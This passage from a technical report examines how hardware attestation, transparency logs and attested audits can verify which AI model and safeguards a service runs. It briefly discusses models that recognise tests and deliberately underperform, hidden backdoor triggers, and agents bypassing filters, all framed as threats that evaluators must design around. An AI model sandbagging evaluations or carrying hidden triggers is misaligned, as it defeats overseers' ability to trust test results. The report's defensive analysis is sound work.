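| Signed releases | Anything that a chosen publisher has signed | The publisher may make a mistake or lose control of its release system |
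| Reproducible build | A file that independent builders can recreate exactly | They need a complete record of how the publisher built it |
| Attested build | A file that a measured program produced inside a TEE | The TEE and the build program must be trustworthy |
| Measured policy | Any configuration that satisfies a fixed set of rules | The rules may leave something out |
| Transparency log | Any release listed in a public record | Someone has to inspect the releases |

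Signed releases let the hospital approve a publisher once instead of approving each version. But in early 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM is a widely used program for connecting to AI models. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the attackers got in through a compromised dependency in the project's release system. A verifier that automatically accepted every official release would have accepted this one.

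Reproducible builds offer some protection against such attacks, because independent builders can compile the published source code and compare hashes. The method works well for ordinary software, and over 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system are reproducible in continuous tests by Debian. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can retrain a model and get the same bits, so independent builders have to start from the finished weights.

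Even the step from finished weights to a quantized model is hard to reproduce. Often the model's developer signs the original weights, but someone else makes and publishes the quantized version that people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the files exactly. GGUF has no place to record the build environment, so this result does not suggest that publishers were hiding anything.

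Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight quantized files from four of the collections. The published descriptions were not enough to reproduce the main 4-bit files, but after adding two missing details, they matched seven of the eight files exactly. One detail was how the compiler had combined multiplication and addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. If the compiler merges the two operations, the computer rounds only at the end and gets 0.0021. Fixing this compiler setting made the output identical on all platforms tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%.

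An attested build can help when exact reproduction is impractical. The publisher runs the quantization program inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the program, the original weights and the new file. The hospital can then trace the quantized model to the signed original without repeating the work. Neither kind of build can reveal a fault already in the original. Liu and Tsai note that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become harmful only after honest quantization.

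A measured policy accepts a range of configurations. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes such a policy for its encrypted model service. On AMD servers, the policy lists approved values for the startup software, sets minimum versions for the processor's firmware, and fixes the rules for which containers can run. Cohere signs each release of the policy and records it in a public log. The attestation result includes a hash of the policy that the verifier applied, so a customer can compare it with the published file.

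### Apple's public log of releases

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, so a customer can confirm that a release is listed without downloading the whole log. Outsiders can also check that each new version of the log still contains all the old entries. If verifiers accept only logged releases, a provider can't run a special version for one customer without leaving public evidence.

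Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, sets out the process:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each production release to a public log.
2. When a user makes a request, a load balancer suggests a small group of servers to the user's device.
3. The device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match a logged release.
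4. Apple publishes the release's software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner once relevant updates are available.

The design also makes it hard to single out a user, since the load balancer does not learn who sent the request.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, gives researchers tools to check the log, download releases and run them on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on the service. Still, a harmful release could be in use for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Researchers get source code for only some components and have to analyse the rest as compiled programs.

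That inspection matters because attestation confirms that the intended software is running but does not rule out bugs or backdoors in it (*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, 2024). A log makes the software available for inspection and keeps a permanent record of a bad release, but it does not stop Apple from approving one.

PCC originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would also go to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. This is sensible because attacks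 such as DDRop can falsify Intel's measurements.

The Google version launched before all its protections were in place. Apple planned to add them gradually during a summer preview and promised to publish the software, as it does for its own servers. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also did a conventional audit of PCC's provisioning system, but Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the year to April 2026, before the expansion.

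Other providers would find PCC hard to copy because Apple controls the users' devices as well as the server software, and can make every device check the log. Cohere's customers have to install a proxy to get similar protection.

### What a model's name refers to

Evaluators usually test a model under its public name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that the results stay useful only if others can tell which system they tested. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

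The paper defines r(i; c) as the configuration that a name i leads to in a context c, such as a particular date, country or type of account. The name is stable over a set of contexts C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety claim is "bound" if the name is stable in every context where people want to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may still be true of the system that the evaluators tested, but nobody else can tell whether they are using that system.

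This affects researchers who try to repeat a result, auditors who certify a model before release, and customers who use a model through a different provider. If an auditor tests a model in March and a hospital starts using it in May, the hospital has to know whether its model is the one the auditor tested.

OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with some answers, which it describes as identifying the server configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this identifier could solve the problem. Over two months, they sent the same prompt with fixed settings from one account and collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers, even when the name included a release date.

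The result shows that a customer cannot use these fingerprints to recognise the system that someone else evaluated. It is much weaker evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI does not explain exactly what alters a fingerprint, and some changes may not have affected the answers. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

The paper defines instability as a name leading to "materially different" configurations, which leaves open who decides what is material. If every difference counts, the hospital's provider has 1,800 separate systems, and testing one proves nothing about the others. Attestation has the same difficulty. Ristea and Mavroudis say that any change to the configuration gives a different report, but only changes to measured parts do, and many of those are harmless.

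A measured policy could be a practical compromise. An evaluator could test a sample of the configurations that a policy allows, then publish the results with the policy's hash. A customer could later check that the server still satisfies that policy, even if it now uses a different GPU. The evaluator would have to include combinations likely to cause trouble and show that the sample adequately represents the other allowed configurations.

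### Requests that pass through other companies

If the hospital uses a gateway, the model may receive a different prompt from the one the hospital sent, even when the server configuration is fixed. The gateway may add instructions to the prompt, remove personal details or shorten the answer. If it changes the prompt, the server's receipt will contain a hash of the altered request, which will not match the hospital's copy.

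*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to record these changes. The customer adds a field to the request asking for a signed statement, and can include a nonce. The final signer, called the issuer, returns the answer with a signature that links the hashes of the request and the answer. If a gateway changes the request, it signs a receipt containing the request's hashes before and after the change. The hospital can follow these receipts from its own request to the one the service processed. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer.

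Some gateways routinely add data to requests, such as a tracking number, that the customer may not care about. AEX therefore lets the customer choose which parts of the request the signature covers. If the customer lists the system prompt as a protected field but doesn't send one, the signature records that it was absent. A gateway then can't add one in that field without causing a mismatch.

Many services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

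chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ || H(i || pieceᵢ))

The chain starts from the hash of the request. If someone removes, changes or reorders a piece of the answer, the final value no longer matches the signed one. The signer can also sign the partial answer at points along the way, so a customer whose connection fails knows which part is genuine. AEX doesn't allow these partial signatures if a gateway has changed the answer, because the original pieces may no longer correspond to the ones the customer received.

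AEX does not identify the weights or the hardware, and it does not rule out a hidden system prompt added by the provider. A receipt shows that a gateway reported a change, but not that the change was reasonable. A dishonest issuer can sign a false record, although keeping its key inside an attested TEE would make this harder. Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations.

### How strict to be, and who decides

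A strict list of reference values can make a verifier reject honest servers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a known GPU attestation problem whose only workaround is to fully stop and restart the virtual machine. A hospital whose verifier rejects any server that fails a check would lose its service until the restart. Strict lists can also delay urgent repairs. After the faulty vLLM release in May 2026, the developers issued two emergency patches within days, and a verifier with a fixed list would have rejected both until someone approved them.

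Loose policies let in more mistakes. Suppose an engine has 26 releases a year, and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that a week of review would find. A verifier that accepts every release immediately has about a 23% chance of admitting at least one of these flaws in a year. Waiting a week would avoid them but would also delay every security fix by a week. Approving a wider range of hardware also weakens statistical checks such as Token-DiFR.

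The best policy is probably strict about some parts and flexible about others. The hospital could require exact hashes for the weights, template, system prompt and filters, and accept any recent driver that has passed the manufacturer's checks. Cohere makes a similar distinction on Intel servers, where out-of-date firmware causes a warning instead of a failure, and advises customers with sensitive data to review the warning. For the hospital, an automatic refusal might be better if the missing update fixes a flaw that allows reports to be forged.

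Whoever controls the verifier's policy makes these decisions, and that is often the company being examined. Cohere writes the policy that approves its own software, and Apple approves its own releases. This protects reasonably well against a dishonest data centre employee, but less well against the company itself. Customers can write their own policies, though few know enough about inference engines to do so. Instead, the provider and an independent reviewer could both sign each policy, and the model's developer could supply tests of the template and precision.

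Approvals also need an end date. An old release keeps its valid hash and signature after someone finds a flaw in it, so a dishonest operator could reinstall it and pass attestation. A transparency log does not prevent this, because old entries stay in the log permanently. The verifier needs a separate policy that lists the currently approved releases or sets a minimum version number, and it must also reject older copies of that policy. If the hospital's verifier has recorded that it received version 12 of the policy, an attacker can't make it accept version 11 again. A key service should apply the same policy before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

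A minimum version can block a rollback even when a rollback is the right repair, as it was for GPT-4o and for Anthropic's faulty TPU setting. Suppose version 8 of the serving software has a serious bug that version 7 does not. If the verifier's minimum is already 8, the provider can republish version 7's code as version 9 and raise the minimum to 9. The hospital's server then runs the older, working code, and the verifier rejects version 8.

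## Can safety be attested if a hash cannot express it?

If the hospital's policy is up to date and every measurement matches, the hospital knows which model, template and filters it is using. It still does not know whether the model will invent a drug allergy in a patient's summary, because a hash identifies a file without describing what the file does.

A harmless change to one weight gives a model a new hash, while an unchanged weights file can produce careful summaries for a hospital and convincing scam emails for someone else. Much also depends on the system around the model. If the model can only write summaries, a malicious instruction hidden in a patient's notes can at worst produce a bad summary. If the model can also send email and keep notes between sessions, the same instruction could leak records or spoil later summaries for other patients.

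### Checking behaviour instead of identity

This problem is older than language models. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued that a verifier who approves a program's hash is trusting the vendor's word about how the program behaves. They also noted that a hash taken at startup doesn't cover the program's later state and input, and that lists of hashes cannot keep up with patches.

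They proposed that trusted software on the remote machine should examine the program. This software was a language virtual machine, like the one that runs Java programs, and is unrelated to a confidential virtual machine. Ordinary hashes still identify the language virtual machine and everything beneath it. It then checks the application for the verifier, by analysing the code or monitoring it as it runs, and signs the findings. The verifier accepts any application that passes, whoever wrote it.

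Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes. One protected a file-sharing network in which a dishonest member could flood a victim with traffic by sending false search results. The verifier sent each member's virtual machine a small program to confirm that outgoing messages gave the sender's real address and offered only files that existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the check. The other prototype served a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. Before assigning work, the project's server had the virtual machine test each volunteer's computer for speed and accurate arithmetic. The team had no trusted hardware, so the chain of certificates started with the operating system instead of a chip.

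Both prototypes checked properties that a programmer can state exactly. A program can compare two network addresses, but nobody has an equally exact rule for deciding whether a medical summary is safe.

### Adding a certifier

Sadeghi and Stüble made a similar case in the same year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, with more concern for competition. They warned that a company that can examine only a few configurations will accept the popular ones and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Locking data to an exact configuration also makes the data inaccessible after a harmless update, and a full list of a machine's software helps attackers. They suggested that a machine instead prove that it has a property, such as strict separation between programs, without revealing its configuration.

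Ideally, the hardware would work out the property itself, but they considered this difficult or impossible in practice, so they added a certifier that both sides trust. The certifier examines a configuration and signs a certificate stating that it has the property. After an update, the machine needs only a certificate for the new version. If someone later finds a bug that undermines the property, the certifier has to revoke the old certificate. They were not satisfied with the simple solution, which is to give certificates short expiry dates.

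Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, turned this idea into the first complete cryptographic protocol:

1. The certifier signs a certificate that pairs a configuration with a property, and then takes no further part.
2. The machine's TPM, its security chip, hides the configuration in a number called a commitment. It signs the commitment together with the verifier's nonce.
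3. The machine produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid certificate for the requested property, and that the certificate covers the configuration in the commitment.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the proof. It learns that the machine has the property but not which configuration it runs.

The commitment is C = gᶜ × hʳ mod P, where c is the configuration, r is a random number, and g, h and P are public. With toy values of g = 2, h = 3 and P = 23, configuration 5 and random number 4 give 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. Configuration 6 and random number 8 also give 16, so the verifier cannot tell which configuration the commitment contains. At realistic sizes, with a P of 1,632 bits, the machine cannot feasibly find a second pair that fits, so it cannot change its answer later. The machine can also prove that its configuration is not on a list of revoked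 ones without revealing the configuration.

The cryptography protects the machine's privacy, but the attestation of a property is only as reliable as the certifier's examination. Chen and colleagues note that certifiers usually accept liability for deliberate misconduct but not for weaknesses they missed. The certifier also has to see the software, which an AI company may not allow, and the certifier's signature does not prove that anyone examined it.

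### Replacing the certifier with a measured program

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) addresses these last two problems by running the examination inside a TEE. It assumes that the developer of a secret program may cheat, so it uses an attested build to link the program to its source code and a second TEE to examine the code.

1. The developer gives the source code and build settings to a builder program in a TEE. The builder signs a report containing the hashes of both and the measurement that the finished program will have when it loads.
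2. The developer gives the same source code and settings to an auditor program in a TEE, which runs a public list of tests. The auditor signs a report with the hashes, the test settings and the verdict.
3. The developer installs the finished program on a server and sends both reports to the verifier.
4. The server attests in the usual way, which gives the verifier the measurement of the running program.
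5. The verifier works out the expected measurements of the builder and auditor from their published code, and uses them to check the two reports.
6. The verifier checks that the hashes link up.

The table shows the last step with invented two-character hashes.

| Signed by | Source code | Build settings | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 3f | a1 | 9c | |
| Auditor | 3f | a1 | | No serious warnings |
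| Running server | | | 9c | |

If the developer showed the auditor a clean version of the source code but built the program from another version, the source hashes would differ. If the developer installed a different program, its measurement would not be 9c. The verifier receives only the hashes of the source code and the program, which keeps both secret as long as nobody can guess their contents. That is a safe assumption for a large program, but an outsider could guess a system prompt of a few words and confirm the guess by hashing it.

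The two reports need no nonce, because they describe finished work that the developer can reuse for every server running the program. If the manufacturer revokes the TEE's firmware version, the developer has to repeat the build and the audit on updated machines. The new build may produce a file with a different hash, in which case the developer would also have to reinstall the program.

The meaning of the verdict depends on the test. A formal proof checker can establish that the code satisfies a precise statement, given the stated assumptions. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large amounts of random input, can show at most that nothing failed during the run. Imamura leaves each customer to decide how much a verdict is worth.

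The same design can cover secret model weights behind an open-source server. The weights are already in their final form, so no build is necessary. The auditor program runs a benchmark on them, such as one measuring how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input, and signs the score and the weights' hash together. The serving machine runs public code inside a confidential virtual machine, and its attestation report includes the hash of the weights it loaded. The hospital can inspect the server's code, confirm that this code is running, and check that the two hashes match. It then knows the score of the loaded weights without seeing them, although the benchmark may have used a different serving configuration.

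Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes, on Python code inside an Intel SGX enclave, and signed the findings together with the code's hash. It did not test this example or any other AI model. It covered only the creation of the audit report, so the chain of checks remains a design.

### Signed facts about models and data

Other researchers have applied this approach to machine learning models. Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, intended use and test results, but readers have to take its contents on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, replaced some of these claims with statements signed by programs inside TEEs. Laminator uses four programs, which cover different stages of a model's life:

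- The **dataset program** calculates facts about the training data, such as the proportion of women.
- The **training program** trains the model and links its hash to the data and settings.
- The **evaluation program** measures accuracy, fairness or resistance to misleading inputs.
- The **inference program** links each output to the model and input.

A customer can chain these statements. The hospital might learn that an output came from a model with a particular hash, that this model scored 81% on a test set, and that an organisation it trusts has certified the test set. The certificate is necessary because a TEE can attest to which data it read, but not to whether the data was suitable.

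The added time was small for long jobs, at most 2.05% for facts about datasets, 0.32% for training and 0.35% for measuring accuracy. For single outputs, it ranged from about 40% to 3,955%. The highest figure came from the smallest model, which ran in less than a millisecond, while the hardware's signature took about 29 milliseconds. When the program signed outputs with its own key instead, the added time fell to between 17% and 117%.

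Laminator ran only on CPUs, with models of at most 15 million weights. Its successor, PAL\*M, combines Intel TDX with a confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU and handles language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports that attestation added 0.12% to 10.11% to the time needed to evaluate a model and 4.7% to the time needed to quantize one.

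Large datasets were harder to attest because they usually stay on disk while the training program reads records in random order, so the host could swap a record between the check and its use. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores their order. In a simplified version that adds the hashes, records that hash to 17, 42 and 58 give 117 in any order. PAL\*M's method added about 68% to the time for calculating facts about a dataset, but the developer has to calculate them only once per dataset.

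These signed facts prove less than they may seem to. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Attestation can confirm that a developer ran a program for private training, but the model may still reveal personal details if the program has a bug.

### Running a safety benchmark in a TEE

*Attestable Audits*, a separate project from Imamura's despite the similar name, applied the idea to safety tests of a language model. It deals with the common case where the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the test questions. The auditor shows the questions only to a regulator, who agrees to them in advance. The developer and auditor then check the TEE's attestation and send their encrypted files to the TEE. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's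 code can interfere with the measurements. It releases only one overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, news summaries, and messages that might draw out toxic replies. The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, which had no GPU, so the team quantized the model to 4 bits.

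| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU server | Ordinary GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives its cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the cost of the ordinary CPU server. In the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, and the team expects a version with confidential GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU service. The small slowdowns in PAL\*M's evaluations suggest that even this estimate may be too high.

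The design also allows a developer to serve the original model but test the quantized one as an approximation. The quantized model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, which gives some reason for caution, although a shorter prompt limit may explain part of the gap. A safety score could shift in either direction, so testing the version that customers will use is more reliable.

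The toxicity results are too uncertain to rank the models. A rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate from roughly 1% to 4%. In a comparison outside the enclave, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies. The team suggests that quantization may have little effect on toxicity, but a test of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

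### Proving that a filter ran

A developer can also attest a safeguard that acts on every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, published in March 2026, does this for filters on AI agents. An open-source program containing the filter starts inside a TEE, which measures it. The program then loads the developer's secret agent and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the response. The user can then confirm that this exact response came through the published program.

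The team simulated three kinds of cheating: changing a line of the filter's code, altering the report, and altering the response. The user's checks caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and producing each report added another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

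The proof covered less than a user might assume. The main filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It ran outside the measured program, which called it through the gateway OpenRouter. The attestation report therefore showed that the program had requested a safety check, but the user had to trust an outside service to run the right classifier. In the team's demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question, so a user could prove that the agent's reply had passed the filter but not which question it answered.

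The filters also made many mistakes. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A second filter, which checks factual claims by searching the web, caught 81% of false claims. The paper warns developers not to advertise a valid proof as proof of safety. Because the filter's code is public, a malicious developer can test against it until harmful answers pass. An agent whose code is secret might bypass the filter altogether if it can run commands inside the enclave, so the paper recommends restricting the developer's part to text prompts.

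### How much a perfect score allows

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in the test. But a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests, and a popular service could receive that many requests in a few hours.

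| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The main obstacle to larger tests is writing independent prompts and judging the answers, rather than computing power. If each prompt uses 100 tokens, three million prompts would take one GPU 17 days and cost about $360 at the GPU price in *Attestable Audits*. The CPU enclave would need about five years and $17,400.

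Mistakes in judging and similar prompts both weaken the bound. If an automatic judge catches 54% of harmful answers, as Llama Guard 3 did with unsafe messages, then detecting no failures in 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.1% / 0.54, or about 0.18%. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions with ten wordings each, and the model treats every wording alike, the test provides only as much evidence as 300 prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%.

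### Requests unlike the test

The calculation applies only to requests drawn from the same mixture as the test prompts. If the auditor tested in English and a tenth of the hospital's notes are in Portuguese, the result provides no bound for those notes. It also provides no bound for longer documents, new tools, or conversations in which the model has already made a mistake, if the test prompts didn't include them.

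Attackers are a harder case because they look for failures. Even an unskilled attacker who sends 1,000 ordinary requests to a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A skilled attacker will concentrate on the kinds of request that work, so the average failure rate is a poor predictor of their chances.

Someone who controls the training could also add a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. If the trigger is a particular string of eight digits, a test prompt with a random eight-digit string has a 1 in 100 million chance of containing it. Three million such prompts would have about a 3% chance of finding the trigger, and ordinary prompts would have almost none. Attested training could show which data and program produced the model, but an auditor would still have to find the trigger in the data.

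A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Benchmark questions often have a distinctive format, and *Attestable Audits* cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model does this, its test results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use, however many prompts the auditor sends. Encrypting the questions stops the developer from training on them, but the model must still receive them unencrypted, so it may recognise the test. An auditor could reduce the problem by testing on real requests, with the customers' permission, inside the TEE that serves them. However, the auditor would find some harmful answers only after customers had received them, and might rarely see requests from attackers.

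### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can run many audits and publish only the best result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of prompts, and it passes an audit only if it gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts. It has about an 8% chance of passing one audit. If the developer runs 20 audits with different sets of prompts, the chance of at least one pass is 82%. The TEE's signature on the passing result would be valid, and all the hashes would be correct.

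Imamura accepts that a verdict means only that one audit gave one result, and recommends that customers specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever a developer presents. If the hospital's policy names the prompts, the sampling settings and the pass mark, the developer can't choose an easier test. But the developer could still make tiny changes to the weights, which might alter a few borderline answers, and test each version until one passes.

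A log of attempts would expose this. Imamura suggests that developers could record audit results in a public append-only ledger, like a transparency log. If developers decide what to record, the ledger will contain only successes. The auditor program should therefore register each attempt before starting the test, and continue only if it receives a receipt. An entry with no result would then show that someone had stopped a test early. If the log showed 20 attempts, a reader could combine them to estimate the failure rate from 10,000 prompts, about 50 of which would have produced harmful answers.

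Logging works only if the developer has no copy of the questions. Otherwise, the developer could test the model against them on an ordinary server and run the audit in the TEE only once the model was ready. Even secret questions become less useful with each audit, because the results hint at which changes help. Repeated audits therefore need new questions. If the developer keeps the model unchanged throughout, repeated audits can also tighten the statistical bound. Ten clean audits, each with 3,000 new prompts, reduce it from 0.1% to 0.01%.

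A signature may also make a poor benchmark look authoritative. A model could get a perfect score on questions that are too easy or have little to do with medicine, and a customer might see only the word "attested". The signature does at least identify the test, so researchers can examine it if the auditor later releases the questions. *Proof-of-Guardrail* expects the research community to settle which filters count as good practice, since few users can judge for themselves, and it could do the same for benchmarks. A user of *Attestable Audits* could also show a regulator the signed record of a harmful answer as evidence that the audit missed something.

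### Properties that code can enforce

Some safety properties can be checked without sampling a model's answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish between controlling a program as it runs, analysing its code, and relying on a certifier. The first two suit the ordinary software around a model much better than the model itself. An auditor can read a server's code and confirm that it discards every prompt, but nobody can yet read a language model's billions of weights and work out how it will respond to every request.

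| Property | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The server does not log prompts | Code review, or a formal proof that prompts never reach storage or an outside connection | Bugs in the server or in the software beneath it |
| One customer's text cannot affect another's session | A new virtual machine with empty memory for every session | Data that tools or outside services keep |
| The agent cannot send email | A measured program that gives the agent no email tool or general internet access | Another tool that can pass messages on |
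| Every answer goes through a named filter | A measured program with no other route to the customer | Harmful answers that the filter misses |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Tests on a sample of requests | Untested requests, hidden triggers and recognised tests |
| Medical summaries are accurate | Tests on a sample of notes, with doctors as judges | Unusual patients and mistakes by the judges |

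Attestation helps a lot with the first four properties, because an auditor can inspect the code once and a customer can then confirm that the same code is running. This assumes that nobody has forged the report or broken into the server. For the last two, attestation can make a test result harder to fake, but the result is still an estimate.

Code can ensure that the filter runs every time, but only tests can show how often it is right. An auditor should report these separately, because otherwise a filter that checks every message but catches only 54% of the unsafe ones would look much better than it is.

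Developers can sometimes replace a property that they can only test on samples with one that they can enforce. Testing cannot show that a model will never try to send patient notes to an outsider, but the hospital can require a measured server whose only outside connection is the encrypted channel to the hospital, so that any attempt would fail. Starting every session with empty memory would also keep one patient's details out of another's summary. Neither measure would stop the model from inventing an allergy, so a doctor would still need to compare the summary with the notes.

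## Could a regulator or treaty inspector rely on these checks?

The hospital can change provider if a check fails, but a regulator or treaty inspector has to deal with a party that may want to cheat, owns the hardware and can keep everyone else out of the building. Cankaya plans for the worst case in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In this case, a government and all its companies work together to hide violations. They could test an attack in secret on a copy of the inspection equipment and use it only once it worked reliably.

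The inspector may also be dishonest. A rival state's inspectors might try to steal the weights, the training data or users' prompts, so the operator will not let those leave its building, and the inspectors have to check evidence they cannot read.

### What an inspector would want to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. It distinguishes between checking that the operator's declared work is accurately described and allowed, and checking that the operator hasn't left anything out. An inspector would want to check four claims.

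| Claim | Useful evidence | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The served model is the one that evaluators tested | The same model hash in the evaluation and in records of service | Use code that switches to a safer model for questions about safety |
| Only approved models run | Sampled records that all trace back to approved models | Leave the other work out of the records |
| The records cover all the work on the declared machines | Network traffic, power readings and running time | Pass off hidden work as inefficiency |
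| The operator has declared all its machines | Chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence | Build a secret data centre |

Baker and colleagues point out that such a system is only as strong as its weakest check. If the first three checks each have a 95% chance of catching a violation, and the last, which looks for secret data centres, has a 20% chance, a rational violator will build a secret data centre.

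### Undeclared machines and undeclared work

Suppose a company owns 12,000 GPUs and declares 10,000 of them. All 10,000 could produce valid attestation reports with approved hashes, but the inspector would learn nothing from those reports about the other 2,000. Each report covers only the machine that signed it, and the inspector can't send a nonce to a server they don't know about.

Finding hidden machines requires other methods. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, although many existing chips have not been tracked this way. They also recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If 100 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With ten carefully chosen people, the chance falls to 18%.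 They warn that this kind of evidence may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

A company could also hide work on machines it has declared. Chips with suitable security features could keep a secure count of the work certificates they have signed. If a chip has signed 5,000 certificates and the company hands over 4,800, the inspector knows that 200 are missing.

Without such chips, the inspector can compare the declared work with the machines' capacity:

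chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilization)

Suppose a company runs 1,000 GPUs for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. Each GPU can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and well-written software reaches 50% of that. If the company declares 3.24 × 10²² operations, this accounts for 18,000 chip-hours at that rate and leaves 6,000 unexplained. The company may have used them for a secret model, or its software may have reached only 37.5% of the peak. Power readings could help distinguish these cases, but Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error. The method is therefore better at detecting a large secret project than a small one.

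### From the network cable to the sealed room

Cankaya's system records the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world using network taps, which copy everything passing along a cable.

1. **Capture.** A glass splitter on the optical fibre sends a copy of the traffic to the tap. The tap hashes groups of network packets without knowing which ones contain the hospital's notes.
2. **Commitment.** The tap sends the hashes to the inspector over a fibre that the operator can also read. The operator recomputes them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
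3. **Storage.** The operator keeps the original data, along with a list that links the hashes to particular requests, models and settings.
4. **Selection.** The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the data centre.
5. **Disclosure.** The operator gives the facility the matching data. If any data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
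6. **Re-execution.** At least three separate computer systems, trusted respectively by the operator, the inspector and a third party, reconstruct the request and run the model again.
7. **Result.** The systems also check whether the rules allow this model and this use. If they agree, the facility releases a very short result, such as the hashes of the records that passed.

The facility needs fast AI chips, which one side may not trust. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side a small, simple computer that sends the inputs to the fast chips but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip can't just copy it.

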